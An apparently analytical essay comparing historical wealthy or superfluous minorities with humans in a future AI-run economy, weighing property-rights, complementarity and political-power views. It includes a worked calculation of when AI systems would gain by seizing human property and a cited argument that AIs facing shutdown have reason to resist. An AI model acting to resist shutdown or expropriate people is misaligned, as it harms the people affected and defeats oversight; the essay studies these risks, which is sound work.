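# What happened to wealthy or economically superfluous minorities among majorities

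## The question and the terms

Small groups have often owned far more than their share of a country's land, trade or money while living among people who could have taken it from them. Examples include landed nobles, colonial settlers, and trading peoples such as the Jews of Europe and the Chinese of Southeast Asia. Pensioners are in a milder version of this position because they draw an income that younger taxpayers could vote to cut. Some of these groups kept nearly everything for generations. Others paid more tax, sold their land at a price the state set, or lost it without compensation. In the worst cases, the majority drove them out or killed them. The question is under what conditions a majority left such a group alone.

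Political thinkers long expected a poor majority to take the property of the rich. Amy Chua, then a law professor at Duke University, collected their warnings in *The Paradox of Free Market Democracy* (Chua, 2000). Adam Smith reckoned that for every very rich man there must be at least five hundred poor, whom want and envy drive to seize his possessions. James Madison feared that universal suffrage would give complete power over property to people who owned none. David Ricardo wanted to extend the vote only to people with no interest in overturning property rights, and Thomas Babington Macaulay predicted that votes for working men would end in "one vast spoliation".

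In the rich democracies, the old fear that majorities would expropriate the wealthy proved wrong. Markets and elections have coexisted for two hundred years in the United States and for half a century or more in at least a dozen other developed countries, which Chua counts among the great surprises of modern history. Elsewhere the fear has been borne out more often. White Zimbabweans made up 1 per cent of the population and held 70 per cent of the best land when Robert Mugabe, who had first won office in 1980 on a promise to expropriate them, encouraged the violent seizure of ten million acres. No general rule about majorities fits both records. A list of famous confiscations will also overstate the danger, because historians write about seizures and mostly leave out minorities who collected rents undisturbed for a century.

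### Wealthy minorities and superfluous ones

An economically superfluous minority is a group whose income does not depend on work that the rest of society needs. "Superfluous" here describes the group's labour, not the worth of its members. Being superfluous is also different from being wealthy. A wealthy merchant who alone knows the buyers in a distant port is not superfluous, because his neighbours need his work. A pensioner on a modest state pension is superfluous but not wealthy. A rentier landlord, who lives on rents and leaves the farming to his tenants, is both.

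A landlord can be both wealthy and superfluous, because society needs his land badly but hardly needs him. His tenants can keep farming after he is gone, whereas a merchant's buyers may be lost when he leaves. A minority's wealth gives the majority a motive to seize it, and the majority has one less reason to hold back if it doesn't need the minority economically. Pensioners have no estate to seize, but the state can save money by breaking its promise to pay them. Each pension may be small, but the total bill can be very large.

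Two terms from the literature on ethnic minorities cover groups on both sides of this division. A middleman minority is an ethnic or religious minority concentrated in trade, lending or brokerage between rulers and the majority. The sociologist Hubert Blalock coined the phrase in 1967, according to *Middleman Minorities*, a reference entry by Karen Manges Douglas and Rogelio Saenz. The standard account is Bonacich's *A Theory of Middleman Minorities* (1973), whose examples include Jews in Europe, Armenians in Turkey, Asians in East Africa and Parsis in India. Bonacich came to think the name was a misnomer. In her view, these groups had in common a preference for livelihoods that a family could sell quickly or carry away, which include tailoring and goldsmithing as well as moneylending.

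"Market-dominant minority" is Chua's term for an ethnic minority that owns a share of business far above its share of the population. In Prospect's *Vengeful majorities* (2003), she gives the example of the Chinese in the Philippines, who made up about 1 per cent of the population and controlled about 60 per cent of the private economy. These are round figures from a magazine essay, and "controlling" a business is a looser criterion than owning it. She also sets no threshold for dominance, so borderline cases are open to argument. Market-dominant and middleman minorities overlap, but they are not the same. White farmers in Zimbabwe dominated a market but were not middlemen, while a community of small shopkeepers can stand between rulers and peasants without owning much.

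### The ladder of outcomes

What happened to these groups falls into six broad outcomes, from mild to severe.

| Outcome | What happens to the minority |
|---|---|
| Relative decline | Its share of total wealth or power falls, though it may be growing richer |
| Heavier taxes | It keeps its property and pays the state more each year |
| Compensated buyout | The state forces a sale at a price it sets, and pays in cash, bonds or shares |
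| Confiscation | The state or another group takes its property and pays nothing |
| Expulsion | It has to leave the country or region, usually without whatever it cannot carry |
| Killing | The state or members of the majority kill its members |

Expropriation is the wider term. It means that a state or group takes property against the owner's will, with or without payment, so it covers both buyouts and confiscation. UNCTAD's *Expropriation* (2012), a guide to investment treaties from the United Nations' trade and development body, lists four conditions under which international law permits it: a public purpose, no discrimination, due process of law, and compensation. A taking aimed at one ethnic group would seem to fail the second condition even if the state paid in full.

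Confiscation, compulsory purchase and taxation overlap in practice. The law firm Aceris Law uses "confiscation" for any compulsory acquisition without *adequate* compensation, which would include a forced sale at a tenth of the value. Limiting the word to acquisitions without any compensation is clearer, but it requires recording the size of any payment, because an owner paid in bonds that inflation wipes out ends up about as badly off as one paid nothing. Expropriation can also be indirect, which UNCTAD describes as the owner keeping the title but losing all or most of the property's value or control over it. In the "creeping" form, a series of small measures adds up to the same result. A land tax higher than the rent would have much the same effect.

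The treatment of the same people can change greatly within a generation. In the podcast interview AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), the writer Guive Assadi, who says he is no expert on the period, describes Thomas Jefferson's policy towards the Cherokees as a "semi-coerced sale" of most of the tribe's land in return for ploughs, training in modern farming and recognised borders around the rest. That is close to a compensated buyout. Andrew Jackson's administration then stripped the Cherokees of their land and sent them to Oklahoma, which combined expropriation and expulsion. The usual example of plain confiscation is Bolshevik Russia, where the government nationalised industry without compensation between 1918 and 1921. Rwanda is at the far end of the scale. Hutus killed some 800,000 people there in 1994, most of them members of the Tutsi minority that had once ruled the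 country.

Severity is only a rough ordering. An expelled trader with money in a foreign bank may end up better off than a landlord who loses his estate but stays. Some injuries also have no separate place in the ordering. After independence in 1961, Sierra Leone denied citizenship to people of "European or Asiatic origin", including its Lebanese traders. This took away a freedom but left them their shops.

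### Relative decline and absolute loss

Relative decline is a fall in a group's share of total wealth or power. Absolute loss is a fall in what the group itself owns, consumes or is free to do. If a group owns *w* in a society whose total wealth is *W*, its share is *w/W*. That share falls whenever *w* grows more slowly than *W*, but the group loses wealth absolutely only when *w* shrinks. Suppose landowners hold 50 of a society's 100 units of wealth, and an industrial boom raises the total to 1,000 and their holdings to 150. Their share has dropped from 50 per cent to 15, but they are three times as rich. A group can also suffer absolute loss without relative decline. If a war destroys half of everybody's property, the landowners lose half of what they had but keep the same share.

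Confusing the two lets people use the same case to support opposite conclusions. Someone could cite an aristocracy that no longer runs its country as evidence that idle owners fare badly, although its descendants may live better than their ancestors did. Someone else could cite the descendants' comfort as evidence that owners are safe, ignoring that others now decide what tax they pay.

Relative decline can still turn into absolute loss in at least two ways. First, people with a smaller share of a society's wealth usually have less political influence, so they are less able to resist the next tax or land law. Second, the amount of a fixed-supply good that people can buy depends on their share of wealth, so that share matters even to those who don't care about rank. For example, an owner whose income doubles while the price of land rises tenfold can buy only a fifth as much land as before.

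The majority also compares itself with the minority. Chua argues in the Prospect essay that where there is a market-dominant minority, a rise in the majority's living standard matters little to the majority if it remains poor relative to that minority. If she is right, economic growth may not make a wealthy minority safer, even when everyone gets richer.

### Six conditions

Cases as different as a Prussian estate and a state pension can be compared only if the same facts are recorded for each. Six facts seem to matter most: who held power, whether the majority needed the minority, whether the minority had a protector, whether its people and wealth could leave, whether it received payment, and how clearly it was distinguished from everyone else.

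A majority does not necessarily hold power. According to Chua, the Tutsi made up 14 per cent of Rwanda's population and dominated the Hutu majority for four centuries. In Zimbabwe, votes did matter, and Mugabe timed the land seizures for the elections of 2000 and 2002.

A majority needs a minority when the two are complementary, meaning that the minority supplies something the majority wants and cannot easily supply itself. The economist Saumitra Jha set out the logic in *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance* (Jha 2013), using a simple model of a strong local man and a weaker outsider in the same town. If the two sell the same goods, the local can attack to take the outsider's property and perhaps frighten off a competitor. If the outsider sells something that only outsiders can supply, an attack drives away the supplier and raises the price the local will pay in future, so the local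 has a reason to hold back. That reason disappears when locals can easily copy the outsider's skill or seize the thing that makes him useful, and a warehouse or a field is easier to seize than knowledge of a distant market.

A protector is a ruler, army or foreign state that shields a minority from the majority. Siaka Stevens, who turned his elected presidency of Sierra Leone into a dictatorship in the 1970s, allied himself with five Lebanese diamond dealers and took a large share of the profits. Such a ruler needs the minority's money, which is different from the majority needing its services, and his protection may deepen the majority's resentment. Stevens's successors made the same deal with the Lebanese, but a minority can also lose its protection when a ruler falls. When Suharto's dictatorship in Indonesia fell in May 1998, mobs attacked the Chinese minority and about 2,000 people died.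 Protection can even add to the danger. Bonacich reports the argument that middleman minorities serve elites as a buffer, taking the anger of the poor because they deal with the poor face to face.

The departure of people and the departure of wealth have to be recorded separately, because a landlord who emigrates cannot take his land with him. Bonacich argues that middleman minorities took up portable trades because they began as sojourners, migrants who planned to return home and so avoided tying up money in orchards or factories. The ability to leave makes threats against a group less frightening, but it can also make attacks on the group more tempting. In Jha's model, outsiders who compete with locals are better targets than local rivals because they are easier to drive away, while outsiders who complement locals are protected by the prospect of their leaving.

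Payment needs the most detailed record, because the price, the form of payment and what any paper given as payment was worth ten years later can each change how a case is judged.

How sharply a minority stands apart depends on whether people can move in and out of it. For much of Rwandan history Hutu and Tutsi spoke one language and intermarried, and a successful Hutu could "become Tutsi". Belgian officials ended these changes of status by issuing ethnic identity cards, and the leaders of the Hutu Power movement later exploited the division. Chua suggests that social divisions in the United States help the rich, because racism leads poor whites to feel closer to wealthy whites than to equally poor black Americans, and because many people expect to move up. Pensioners stand apart the least, since most workers expect to become pensioners themselves.

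These conditions are not independent, and there are too few cases to separate their effects statistically. Even if each condition were simply present or absent, six of them would give 64 combinations, and most would have no good historical example.

### Why the history has new readers

Interest in these cases now comes partly from people who think about a digital majority, a population of digital minds that outnumbers biological humans. If such minds did nearly all the work, humans might live on what they own, which would make them both wealthy and superfluous, like the rentier landlord. Nobody has observed such a society, so writers compare it to different human situations. Economist Robin Hanson's *Prefer Law to Values* (Overcoming Bias, 2009) compared life among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in, while Beren Millidge used the landed aristocracy in the Industrial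 Revolution. Policy proposals depend on which comparison is used. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue from game theory that humans would be safer if the law let AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue, and historical cases are one of the few independent ways to check whether such rights restrain the stronger party.

There are three competing views about what keeps such a minority safe. The shared-property view is that owners are safe because anyone who robs them weakens the rules that protect his own property. Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* applies this view even to humans who are "pure rentiers". The second view is that safety depends on complementarity, meaning that owners are safe only as long as the majority needs something from them that it cannot copy or seize. The third is that safety depends mainly on political power, and that a minority keeps what those who control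 the votes, the offices and the army allow it to keep.

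## The view that shared property rules protect owners who no longer work

In 2009, Robin Hanson compared humans living among vastly more capable robots to a retiree who has to leave his country and choose another. Someone still working would look for a place that values his skills, sells good things at low prices and limits theft. A retiree can worry less about whether the locals want his skills, but he still needs low prices and protection from theft. Hanson thought that humans would likewise have little to sell and would depend on a law that respected their property. If the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same law, he expected human "retirement income" to buy a comfortable, if not central, place in a very rich society.

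In a follow-up, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he added that modest savings could support many descendants, because interest rates have long been high and typical wages are far above subsistence. Those descendants might still lose the best sea views to richer bidders, a relative decline rather than an absolute loss. He advised using the same institutions within each group as between the groups, and mixing the groups so that many alliances would include members of both.

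The comparison with retirees partly assumes its conclusion, because a retiree can pick a country whose courts already protect people like him and can leave if they stop. Hanson gives humans good reasons to want a shared law, but he says less about why the stronger party would keep obeying it once the weaker party had nothing to offer. Guive Assadi tries to explain why it would.

### Assadi's argument

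In Assadi's account, property rules settle who may use what, so that a homeowner doesn't have to search for an empty house every night. They also reward effort, because someone who owns a restaurant keeps the profit from running it well. The rules hold because each person expects the others to follow them, which makes them what game theorists call a focal point. They don't require mutual affection or an instinct for ownership. Assadi cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm on hunter-gatherers, who forced good hunters to share their kills and occasionally murdered those who refused.

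When a majority strips one group of its property, every remaining owner has to consider that he may be next. People work and invest less when they may lose the proceeds, so there is less to buy, and even owners whom nobody touches end up worse off. Both harms occur whether or not the victims worked. Assadi therefore thinks that a society of AI systems that owned property would have a selfish reason to leave human rentiers alone.

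This conclusion holds only if the stronger owners have no better rule to switch to, and Assadi considers three candidates. The first is property rights only for a single superintelligent system. He concedes that such a system could take everything, since it would have nobody else to alarm, but he puts the chance of the runaway software improvement that might produce it at only 5 to 10 per cent. The second is property rights only for systems that coordinate far better than humans do. Assadi replies that even rational parties fail to reach bargains when they hide information or cannot bind their future selves, and that good coordinators already live alongside poor ones. Amazon, for example, does not rob people who sell ice cream on the beach. The third is property rights only for AIs, simply because they are AIs. He doubts a division between humans and AIs would lead to war, since most divisions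 between groups do not, and he thinks denying AIs rights is the most likely way to make the division matter.

### When taking pays

A hypothetical example shows how much AI systems could gain by taking human property, and so how much fear it would take to deter them. Suppose humans own 5 per cent of all wealth and AI systems own the other 95. If the systems take the human share and divide it in proportion to what they already have, each one's holdings grow by 5/95, or about 5.3 per cent.

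Suppose the holdings yield a steady income *y* each year and their owners discount the future at a rate *r* of 3 per cent. The holdings are then worth *y/r*. If the seizure adds a yearly risk *h* of losing everything, their value falls to *y/(r + h)*. An added risk of 0.5 percentage points cuts the value by about 14 per cent, which leaves each system some 10 per cent poorer after the seizure. With an added risk of 0.1 points, the value falls by only about 3 per cent and each system comes out about 2 per cent ahead. The systems break even at an added risk of about 0.16 points, or one chance in about 630 each year.

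That threshold is low, which supports Assadi's argument, but it rises with the amount that could be taken. If humans owned half of everything, taking it would double the other owners' holdings, and they would gain from it unless the added risk exceeded 3 percentage points a year. Impatient owners are also harder to deter, because they care less about losses in the distant future.

The example also assumes that the takers act together and share what they take. If a single system that owned 1 per cent of all wealth seized the whole human share for itself, it would become six times as rich, while the added risk would fall on every owner. Fear of being next would do little to restrain it, so the other owners would have to stop it. Assadi told AXRP that AI systems might police one another for this reason.

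Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, objected that a useful owner might see no added risk. If AIs did all the work, they could clearly distinguish owners who produce something from owners who produce nothing, and take property only from the second group. In the example, *h* would then be close to zero for every owner with a say in the decision, and taking the property would be profitable.

Assadi replied that useful owners will not stay useful. He imagined three grades of AI, with the weakest still employed when humans are not. If progress continues, the weakest grade will one day be obsolete too, but it will still own what it has saved. He argued that every AI has reason to expect to become obsolete, and that a rule letting owners lose everything once they stop being useful is bad for any owner who expects this.

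This reply could be strong under the same invented numbers. An owner who is certain to lose everything on becoming obsolete in *T* years loses a fraction *e*<sup>−*rT*</sup> of the present value of its holdings, where *r* is the discount rate. At 3 per cent, the loss is 22 per cent if obsolescence is fifty years away and 5 per cent if it is about a century away. A 5 per cent loss just cancels the gain from taking the humans' property, so an owner who expected to be obsolete in less than about a century would do better to leave the humans alone.

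But this holds only if sparing the humans would later protect the owner. Restraint now does not protect the owner if the next generation of systems would rob its predecessors anyway, or would treat old AIs well whatever had happened to humans. An owner that expects to become obsolete might also spend its savings first, or avoid obsolescence by upgrading, which Filan suggested may be easier for AIs than for human brains. Assadi answered that even systems with no fear of obsolescence would employ or trade with weaker ones, and that the weaker ones might refuse to work for the same wages after a seizure of property. Filan pointed out that the strongest systems could take the weaker ones' computers and run more copies of themselves. They left that question open. Assadi also did not want to rely on the security of human retirees as evidence, because norms about the old may be peculiar to humans.

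### War Communism

Assadi's main historical evidence is War Communism, the Bolshevik economic policy of 1918 to 1921. He told AXRP that industrial output fell by 80 per cent, the grain harvest by 40 per cent and the population of Moscow and Petrograd by almost 60 per cent. Economic historians Andrei Markevich and Mark Harrison reconstructed Russia's national income year by year, and their figures confirm the scale of the collapse. The table uses the percentages in *Russia’s Home Front, 1914-1922* (Harrison and Markevich, 2012) for the territory of the interwar Soviet Union.

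| Year | Income per head (1913 = 100) | Large-scale industry | Small-scale industry | Agriculture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1917 | 77 | 73 | 78 | 80 |
| 1918 | 47 | 31 | 74 | 61 |
| 1919 | 41 | 17 | 49 | 53 |
| 1920 | 41 | 17 | 44 | 50 |
| 1921 | 37 | 16 | 49 | 45 |
| 1922 | 43 | 22 | 54 | 54 |

A civil war was going on at the same time, so the fall in output alone does not prove that confiscation was to blame. The timing is better evidence. Markevich and Harrison (2011) point out in *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery* that output fell fastest before the fighting peaked in 1919, and that half of the decline in large-scale industry came in 1918. The Bolsheviks nationalised the banks in January 1918 and the largest industrial firms in June. The output of small workshops, which the state took over later, barely fell in 1918 but dropped by a third the next year.

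Farming also declined, even in provinces without fighting. Harrison and Markevich cite an older study which found that peasants in those provinces sowed 12 per cent less land in 1919 than in 1917, compared with a fifth less in provinces with fighting. They conclude that confiscation and rule by decree were probably the first cause of the disruption, but warn that the subject awaits "a definitive study". The records for 1918 are also the worst of the whole period.

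So Assadi is probably right that confiscation on this scale ruins an economy. But this case doesn't show whether taking property only from *rentiers* would do the same, because the Bolsheviks took from nearly everybody. They requisitioned grain from working peasants, and by late 1920 they had nationalised workshops with one or two workers. Peasants who could not keep their surplus had little reason to grow one, whether or not they worried about what had happened to the landlords.

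The recovery makes the landlords look even less important. In 1921 Lenin's government restored private trade between town and country and let small private industry return. Markevich and Harrison estimate that by 1927-28 farm output was about 11 per cent above its 1913 level and income per head was within about 3 per cent of its 1913 level. Income per head would have been roughly a third higher if the pre-war trend had continued. Still, farming revived once peasants could sell what they grew, without any restitution to the former landlords.

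The peasants did eventually become targets themselves, as Assadi's argument predicts. After the revolution, peasant communities seized most of the nobles' land, often along with the enclosed farms of better-off peasants. From the summer of 1918, the state was taking the peasants' own grain. It blamed the richer peasants, the kulaks, for hoarding, but the searches also hurt many ordinary households. The risk of being next had not stopped the peasants from taking the land, apparently because they didn't foresee it.

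### The other cases

Assadi's favourite example is Alaska, whose non-federal property is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take it, and would easily win a war over it. Assadi thinks they refrain mainly because the seizure would destroy trust in property everywhere. He agreed on AXRP that the example is a hypothetical and not evidence. It is also an easy case for his argument, because Alaskans work and other Americans can readily imagine themselves in their place.

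The Indian princes are closer to the question. Assadi notes that some royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule and lost them only in 1948, after independence (India then paid many former princes a pension for some years). He uses them to show that conquerors with better technology seldom take everything. That seems fair, but he explains similar cases by how useful the conquered people were. In his account, Spain ennobled the Aztec royal family because this made Mexico easier to run, and the Mongols dropped a plan to turn northern China into pasture when an adviser persuaded them to tax the Chinese instead. Rulers who keep an old elite because it helps them govern are not sparing idle owners out of respect for property.

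Cherokee removal is the hardest case for Assadi. The Cherokees had made treaties with the United States, taken up modern farming and modelled their government on the American one. They had gone a long way towards joining the shared system, but they still lost their land. Assadi blames Andrew Jackson's racism and the government's inability to keep white settlers out. He argues that the policy was irrational even on selfish grounds, because other tribes stopped trusting American offers and the later wars cost more.

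The removal may well have been a mistake for the nation, but the settlers, like the lone thief in the example, gained land while the country as a whole paid for the wars. The loss of trust that Assadi describes was among other tribes. He doesn't claim that white owners began to fear for their farms, and if they didn't, the racial line did exactly what Filan feared a line between useful and useless owners would do. Filan also worried that one breach could set off others, which Assadi found "somewhat concerning". Assadi's defence reduces the argument to a claim about what a prudent majority would do, which is weaker than a claim about what majorities have done.

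Assadi accepts Tasmania as the most plausible case of total expropriation that benefited the expropriators. In his telling, rising seas cut the island off about 12,000 years ago, and its small population gradually lost much of its technology, though scholars dispute how much. When British settlers arrived in the nineteenth century, they found no central authority to bargain with. They killed many of the inhabitants and removed the survivors to a penal colony, where most died. Assadi considers the case different because the gap in technology was enormous and the two peoples had never shared a property system. Filan replied that the gap between AIs and humans will presumably be that wide one day. Assadi answered that by then the two would have shared a property system for a long time. His case for human safety therefore depends heavily on early integration, and the Cherokees' experience is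 a reason to doubt how much that would protect people.

His argument also concerns the dangers of *total* expropriation, so it is compatible with heavier taxes and forced sales. He told AXRP that Jefferson's semi-coerced purchase of Cherokee land was economically rational, though he did not call it just.

### Safety through continuing trade

Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, also want AIs to hold property, but they expect peace to come from trade. Under present law, they argue, a company can shut down or reprogram an AI whose goals differ from the company's, which gives the AI a reason to resist and humans a reason to strike first. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. With enforceable contracts, the two sides could make many small deals instead. Humans might, for instance,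 supply computing power in return for a cure for a disease. Over time the expected gains from further deals would outweigh anything either side could win by attacking.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that this requires both sides to keep having something valuable to offer. Computing power is a weak offer in the long run, because a stronger party could seize it. Human work is harder to obtain by theft, and they argue that it may keep its value for longer than many people expect. Humans may stay better at some tasks. Even if they do not, they may keep a comparative advantage, meaning that they give up less than an AI would by doing a particular job. If an AI can earn $1,000 an hour designing drugs, it makes little sense for it to spend that hour on cleaning worth $20 when a slower human could do it.

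Assadi drops this requirement, since his humans may do no work at all. The difference matters because comparative advantage does not guarantee a living wage. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson remarks that when cars replaced horses, most horses' work was no longer worth the cost of keeping them. A majority choosing between trading with a minority in the future and seizing its property now will also compare the value of the minority's work with the value of that property, so trade gives the least protection to people who own a great deal and have little work to sell.

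## The view that owners are safe only while they are needed

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, thinks that owners who no longer work would lose their position even if nobody robbed them. He was responding to the hope that humans could stay in charge of an automated economy just by owning it. His precedent is the landed aristocracy, which entered the Industrial Revolution owning almost all the capital and controlling politics, just when factories, canals and railways needed enormous investment. Within one or two centuries it had at most a minor role. Violence accounts for this in many countries, but Millidge stresses that it happened peacefully in many others. He adds that countries where aristocrats kept control tended to stay poor and fall behind industrial rivals.

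### How owners lose ground

Millidge describes five mechanisms, the simplest of which is that the main form of capital changed. Before industry, capital was mostly farmland, with steady, well-known yields. Factories brought higher but riskier returns, and industrialists could build more of them, so people who began with little overtook the landowners. Owning land may even have been a handicap, because switching to the new capital was costly and outsiders found the new businesses hard to understand.

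Landowners could have tried to protect themselves by selling or mortgaging their estates and investing across the new industries, but Millidge doubts that anyone can invest in a whole economy while it is changing. Most of the growth comes from new firms, so a fund that holds only existing firms misses most of the growth. Even today, no investor can hold a share of every start-up. Many new firms also need little outside money. An industrialist could borrow enough to buy one mill, buy the next with the profits, and never sell a share.

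Newcomers also capture some of the value of property when its owners don't know what it is worth to other people. A landlord knew roughly what a field would yield, and his tenants had few other ways to live, so he could take nearly all the surplus as rent. He knew much less about factories. Suppose a field earns a farmer £20 a year above his costs and would earn a mill owner £500. If landlords compete for tenants and don't know the second figure, the mill owner might rent the field for £30 and keep £470. To prevent this, the landlords would have to act as a monopoly and charge each customer the most he would pay. Millidge expects AI agents to build up their own fortunes by keeping such surpluses, even if humans start out owning everything.

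That depends on whether the newcomers can keep the wealth that reaches them. Mill owners could own property, but an AI system cannot while it is itself somebody's property. An AI that worked for wages might earn no more than its running costs if copies of it were cheap to make. Millidge therefore wants humanity to prevent the rise of autonomous AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and cover their own costs. Assadi recommends nearly the opposite. Assadi thinks property rights would give AI systems a stake in protecting human owners, whereas according to Millidge the same rights would let AI systems outgrow those owners.

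### What a small leak does

The fourth mechanism is dilution, which fast growth speeds up. Suppose that in each round of investment the original owners lose a fraction *l* of their share to newcomers and total wealth grows by a fraction *g*. After *n* rounds, the owners have (1 − *l*)<sup>*n*</sup> times their original share and [(1 + *g*)(1 − *l*)]<sup>*n*</sup> times their original wealth.

If 1 per cent of the owners' share leaks each round, the share halves in about 69 rounds. If total wealth grows by 3 per cent a round, it will be 7.7 times as large by then, and the owners will be 3.8 times as rich as when they started. With a leak rate of *l*, they become poorer only if growth falls below *l*/(1 − *l*), which is about 1.01 per cent a round in this example.

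Millidge thinks owners actually lose far more each round, because incumbents probably keep less than half of the value. If owners lose half their share each round, they have less than 1 per cent of their original share after seven rounds. They also become poorer in absolute terms unless total wealth at least doubles every round.

This calculation applies the leak to old wealth as well as new, which seems to overstate the owners' losses. A landlord who misses the railway boom still has his fields. If only new wealth leaks, a 1 per cent leak hardly matters, because with growth of 3 per cent a round the owners' share would take some 2,400 rounds to halve. A large leak still matters a great deal. If the owners' wealth grows by only 50 per cent each time the economy doubles, owners who once held everything will hold less than 6 per cent after ten doublings. They will be about 58 times as rich,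 in an economy about 1,000 times as large.

Spending also reduces a rentier's share. An owner who spends his whole income never gets richer, so if the economy grows by 3 per cent a year, his share halves in about 23 years, even if he loses none of his wealth.

### Owners and managers

Millidge's last mechanism is that owners may lose control while they still hold their shares. Managers know far more about a company than its shareholders do, and someone with a small stake in a thousand companies has little reason to watch any of them closely. Millidge thinks ownership mostly gives people the power to stop the worst abuses. AI managers would be harder to supervise, because they would be quicker and better informed than shareholders and would work in businesses that shareholders didn't understand.

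*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) raises similar worries. One reader objected that shareholders already understand little about their companies and still do well from them. If AI-run companies behaved the same way, their human owners would get most of the surplus back. That seems a good answer to the worry about income, but it doesn't settle who would make the decisions. The comparison with aristocrats would weaken further if AI systems reliably served their owners, who would then resemble a family that had a tenth of the country's capital and also a tenth of its industrialists and workers devoted to enriching it.

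### Why a state might stop serving people

Shareholders receive their profits only while a state enforces their rights. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states serve people partly because they need them to work, pay taxes and fight. If machines did the work and the fighting, and AI companies paid the taxes, governments would have less reason to respond to citizens. People could permanently lose their influence without a coup or a sudden advance in technology.

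In *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays from 2025, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that powerful organisations care about ordinary people for two reasons: people bring in money, and they can threaten those in power through votes or revolt. Once AI does the work, spending on schools or wages no longer earns a return, so only the second reason is left. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, takes a similar view in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He argues that democracy ultimately rests on the economy's need for the population as a whole, and that its implicit social contract may fail if people lose that leverage.

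Drago and Laine are more hopeful than Millidge about some owners. They expect landlords and energy companies to make more money than ever, because an automated economy would still need land and power. An earlier essay that became part of their series is titled *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most human work). But an automated economy could still use the land if landlords no longer owned it.

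### Countries that live on oil

The closest existing test of this view is the rentier state, a country that gets most of its income from a resource such as oil and so depends little on its people's work. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples and claims that most people in such states live in abject poverty because governments have no incentive to look after them.

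Oman fits this pattern poorly. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries had resource income slightly above $8,000 per person from 1995 to 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and one autocrat then ruled each country for decades. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109, while the president's small circle kept the oil money.

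Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference largely to rulers' fear of revolt. Those who faced a credible threat, as Oman's did, bought support with welfare. Norway's oil wealth also reached its people, but Norway was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

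People whose work the state hardly needs can live well, but in these cases they had some power over their rulers. The cases fit the view that people's treatment depends on political power at least as well as the view that it depends on being needed. Drago and Laine reply that a frightened ruler can return to repression, and that surveillance and armed drones may make revolt hopeless. They may be right, but this is a prediction about future weapons. The oil states are also an imperfect test of what happens to owners, because most of their citizens never owned the oil. They show whether a government will share its income with people it doesn't need, not whether it will take what those people already have.

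### The case that people would keep some leverage

The law paper *How to Count AIs* (2026) is more optimistic about politics. It predicts that humans will keep the vote even if companies run by AI systems become rich, and will use it to bar AI from critical sectors or to limit how large such companies may grow until they have earned trust. The paper disagrees with Amodei about whether votes keep their force when voters have no economic leverage. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, gave a reason to doubt that they do in an interview with Robert Wiblin. Kings once owned everything and held absolute power, at least on paper, but they became figureheads with a very small part of the surplus.

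People might also stay useful longer than this view assumes. Besides comparative advantage, Salib and Goldstein point to "cost disease", the tendency for work that machines have not sped up to become relatively expensive. If people still want things that only humans make, those things could take up a growing share of spending.

Amodei doubts that comparative advantage would help much if AI were thousands of times more productive than humans, because even tiny costs of dealing with humans could cancel the gain. In the earlier example of an AI that earns $1,000 an hour and cleaning worth $20, spending 72 seconds on finding and checking the cleaner would cost the AI $20 and leave nothing for wages. An AI that earned $1 million an hour would lose the same $20 in less than a tenth of a second.

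Another objection, made in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that stories of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technical progress. If progress stalled while humans still did some essential work, the people who did it would keep a bargaining position. Owners who had never worked would gain nothing directly, though they might benefit if the state still had to listen to people who did.

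### Decline that leaves people richer

A group that loses its dominance may lose little else. Millidge concedes that it is probably better to be a minor rich person with a country house today than a powerful lord several centuries ago. He also expects humans who invest well to see their fortunes grow even as their share of the economy shrinks towards zero. Living standards could rise for nearly everyone, and humans may keep political power on Earth longer than economic power and use it to direct some of the surplus to people who no longer work. He imagines the transition taking decades or even centuries.

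Many individual aristocrats did well by joining the new economy. A landowner who leased a site to a mill or bought railway shares made his own family richer, even as he hastened the decline of his class. He seems to have lost little if he cared mainly about his family's comfort.

But the reply works only if the remaining share stays safe. Duvenaud imagines a small remnant of humans who nominally own an economy hundreds or thousands of times larger than today's, but contribute nothing to it and decide nothing. He thinks it unclear whether their property rights would still count in practice, though keeping them alive would be very cheap. In an economy 1,000 times as large, giving them an income equal to everything the world produces now would cost 0.1 per cent of output. Someone with power would still have to be willing to pay it. Millidge himself says that humans' long-run survival would depend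 on how fiercely AI systems competed, and on whether they wanted resources that humans also needed, such as energy.

The comfortable heirs of British peers are a biased sample too. They come from a class that kept its property through industrialisation, so looking only at them leaves out the aristocratic families that revolutions ruined or killed elsewhere.

### What history would have to show

Millidge's example of aristocrats shows that owners can lose their dominance, but it is weaker evidence than it seems that owners are safe only while others need them. That claim requires majorities to have generally spared the minorities they needed and dispossessed the ones they didn't. Merchants who were safe while they were needed support only the first part. Idle owners who collected rents undisturbed for generations would count against the claim, and so would a trading people whom the majority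 expelled while still depending on them.

The order of events also helps show whether usefulness or power protected a group. If usefulness did, the attack should come after locals have learned the group's trade or found another supplier. If the group loses everything within months of its protector's fall while still as useful as ever, power is the better explanation. Useful groups often have power because they are useful, as when a ruler depends on their loans, so the most informative cases are groups that have only one of the two. Pensioners, for example, can vote but do no work, while a foreign trader with no vote or army behind him may supply goods that nobody else can.

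Historians also have to judge how much a majority needed a group without relying on what later happened to that group. Otherwise they can explain away any confiscation by deciding afterwards that the victims were dispensable. And they have to separate the majority's need for the people from its need for their property.

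## The view that political power decides, and what voting majorities did to the rich

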